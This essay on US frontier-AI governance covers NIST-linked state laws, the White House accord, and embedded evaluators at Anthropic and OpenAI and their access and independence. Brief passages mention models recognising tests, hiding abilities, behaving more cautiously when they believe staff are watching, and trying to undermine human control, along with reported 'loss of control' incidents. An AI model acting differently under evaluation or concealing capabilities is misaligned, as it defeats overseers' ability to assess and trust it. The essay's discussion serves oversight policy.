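Texas has tied a legal defence to one of NIST's guidelines. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans AI systems built with certain aims, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Because the defence refers to the latest version, NIST can change what complying with the profile requires by revising it.

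Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as originally passed, offered a similar defence to companies that found and corrected their own violations, if they also followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate national and international standards into it, but names no particular standard. Developers have a lot of freedom in what they write, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its own framework.

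The federal government has been trying to limit such laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to attach conditions to states' broadband funding, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless a court strikes them down, Congress overrides them or the states change them. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on states' own purchase and use of AI.

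### Buyers, insurers and courts

A government can set conditions on the AI it buys without passing a law. In March 2026 the institute partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to establish ways of evaluating AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A test method from this work would bind a supplier once an agency put it in a contract. A supplier that lied about meeting that condition could owe the government triple damages under the False Claims Act.

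Congress has given the Pentagon a firmer instruction in section 1533 of the annual defence act, which calls for a framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, and will guide which models the Pentagon develops and buys. Companies that want military contracts will have a strong reason to pass the tests, but the tests may measure how useful a model is to the armed forces more than how safe it is for anyone else.

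Private customers and insurers could apply similar pressure. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier models. According to The Decoder, AVERI argues that companies might accept audits even without a government mandate if large customers and insurers insisted on them. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

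One such product for AI agents, offered jointly by the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, combines an established audit of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. An insurer has money at stake if an agent causes a loss, so it has a reason to want honest tests. But it mainly cares about losses that the policy covers, and would have little reason to test for a disaster so large that no policy would pay for it.

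Courts can give a standard force after something goes wrong. In American negligence law, a company must take reasonable care, and a judge or jury may consider whether it followed recognised standards. Following them helps its defence but does not guarantee that it will win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which lawyers still cite, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned of. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held these owners responsible because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

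Suppose a patient sues over a chatbot that failed to recognise a heart attack. If the hospital had never retested the chatbot after an update, the patient's lawyer could point to NIST's advice on regular monitoring. A hospital with test records could cite them in its defence, but a jury might still find that missing 1.5% of emergencies was careless.

Frontier developers now face lawsuits too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In disputes over later incidents, lawyers can ask whether a developer followed the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. But lawsuits work slowly, and only after somebody has suffered harm that they can prove.

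### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the heads of five companies signed in person: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the institute, did not sign.

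Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

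Banks and other regulated businesses have used this structure for years. But National Law Review points out that the accord contains no penalties, names no federal agency to supervise it and sets up no government certification. It also doesn't specify what the auditors should test, what qualifications they need or whether anyone should publish their reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors might want to expose each other's failures, but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another.

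The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is worded more weakly in the White House statement that CNA quotes, where the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

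The order of these dates is odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The standards are also internal, so six companies could write six different sets. And the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of these commitments gives NIST a task, although it has more experience writing such standards than any other agency. NIST's closest contribution is the October guideline on incidents, which recommends independent external auditors but lets the developer choose the auditor. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices themselves.

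NIST could gain a role later. The accord states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The Super Intelligence Force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around 1 February.

### Criteria and competence

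To do the job the accord describes, an auditor needs criteria, the competence to apply them, access to the evidence and independence from the company.

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting rules, whereas an auditor under the accord assesses whether a developer's controls are "operating as intended", and the developer decides what is intended. If a developer designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with a weapon and it blocks 91%, the control works as intended. Another developer, whose much better filter blocks 99%, might fail its audit because it aimed for 99.9%.

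An auditor can certify a management system under ISO/IEC 42001, check a developer's conduct against the EU's code of practice, or test whether the developer follows some of NIST's incident practices. But there is no agreed standard for judging whether a frontier model itself is safe enough.

Evaluators have made more progress on the conditions for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, observed in an earlier report that audits were developing at the same time as the technical standards they needed. It advised auditors without agreed standards to disclose their methods so that others could evaluate their work.

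Competent auditors are scarce partly because an audit requires many kinds of expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because people cannot check work they do not understand. Krywko reports this view in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* and notes that no standard defines a rigorous audit.

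Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an audit needs both evaluators who understand how models behave and assurance professionals who know how to examine records and controls. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who may do them could bring it business. The argument is still sound, because someone who can jailbreak a model may not notice that a company has rewritten its minutes, and an accountant may not notice that a model recognises a test.

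Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes the founding of an International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 covers only audits of management systems, so meeting it does not show that an auditing firm can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

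In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to give evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since begun doing this, and their arrangements can be compared to see what access and independence mean in practice.

Anthropic has gone further. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some material relevant to its safety work would help attackers or competitors, so Anthropic lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

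OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot from early December |
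| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or human control | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk teams | Agreed models, training data and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Extra steps before talking to staff who are not pre-approved | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
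| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information | Transluce edits its report, but may publish nothing on internal-only models |

The last restriction on Transluce is serious because a developer's most capable models are often those it has not released, and employees may already be using them for important work. Transluce can study at least one such model but cannot publish its findings about it, though it will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

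Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo's evaluators can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but it also gives the company some control over what its employees' warnings can achieve.

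Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her complaint and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

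Outside evaluators have already influenced the public debate. Boise State Public Radio notes that a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful models by itself. But the evidence behind a finding about risk may also be a trade secret. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that such cases lead to disputes and redactions, according to CNA. If a company redacts the evidence, readers may have to trust the evaluator's reasoning.

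Some evaluators at Anthropic lack METR's rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A reader who sees only that "an independent evaluator" examined a model cannot tell which rules applied.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because the companies choose their evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff, though it may screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Financial conflicts are less of a problem, because Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot and Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on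 "cool off" periods. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have provided access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. An evaluator that embarrassed a company could lose that access as well as a contract.

Sharing an office can also make evaluators less critical. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar, told Krywko that embedding auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Financial auditors face the same risk, which they reduce partly by rotating staff and submitting to inspection by an outside body. No outside body yet inspects the evaluators of frontier models in this way.

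Embedding an evaluator in a company may also affect how the model behaves. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though the average effect was small. An embedded evaluator who uses a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

### Who should choose the auditor?

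The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms against minimum standards and assign one to each audit, so developers would no longer choose their own auditors. Developers would pay fees into a common fund, so a firm that reported bad news would not risk losing its client. The federation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of science in government, does not sell audits, but it naturally favours new federal programmes.

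The plan addresses the worst conflict of interest, but it has two weaknesses. First, the fee scheme is optional, so the developer with the most to hide could stay out unless customers or the law required an audit. Second, a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face political pressure, especially when choosing who audits a company the president dislikes. The federation wants private auditors partly to avoid this pressure, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president.

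Federal research centres could do some of the assessment instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that under Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It suggests that the Pentagon appoint centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experts, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. But they depend on the government and have long worked with the agencies whose benchmarks they would assess, so they are better placed to catch a technical mistake than to challenge a policy.

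The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. No public criteria exist now, so a rejected company cannot tell why it failed.

OpenAI has urged mandatory testing by the institute. Developers could then no longer refuse, but only Congress could impose the requirement, and the institute, with $10 million a year, would need far more money and staff to run the tests. OpenAI has a fairly clear interest in such testing. It already works with the institute and can easily afford the tests, and a single federal system could spare it a different set of rules in every state. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the company's June blueprint for federal rules as "reverse federalism", since it would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

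The industry has also considered running the system itself. In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September, and it would test advanced models before release. It could hire experts at industry salaries, which NIST cannot. But the financial authority answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and without an equivalent for AI the companies would both write the tests and supervise the people running them.

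### Is it too early for standards?

People who want to wait point out that the science is young. A standard adopted in 2024 might have required benchmarks that every leading model now passes, and a company could have met the law's requirements by passing them while missing newer dangers. Companies also tend to resist changes to a standard once they have paid for software, training and certificates. National Law Review similarly argues that, in government rules, a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may last longer than detailed technical instructions.

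Standards can also protect established companies from smaller competitors. If a full audit cost $2 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on one, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. Desai warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller firms, and he wants requirements to match the risk. Large companies also have the staff to sit on standards committees, where they can propose methods they already use.

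Small companies are still at a disadvantage when there is no public standard. In August the White House discussed its unpublished testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), smaller developers were unhappy that the rules were private. A start-up can at least read a published standard, work out what complying would cost and object to it.

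Waiting also leaves each company to write its own rules, as the six signatories are now doing. Desai notes that two developers could fulfil the accord with assessments of very different rigour. Customers would be unable to compare the assessments, and a company that chose a strict auditor would get no credit for it. The companies' methods could also become as hard to change as a formal standard, without having gone through the public comment and appeals that a standards body has to allow.

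Waiting makes the most sense for pass marks and specific benchmarks, which go out of date quickly and depend on unsettled science. It makes much less sense for rules about auditors. A standard could already require auditors to disclose who chose and paid them, which models and staff they could not reach, what the company redacted and how uncertain their results are. They could do this without knowing how to measure whether a model is safe, and it would cost a small firm little. NIST could draft such a standard now and offer it to a standards body, as it is doing with its zero drafts on testing and documentation.
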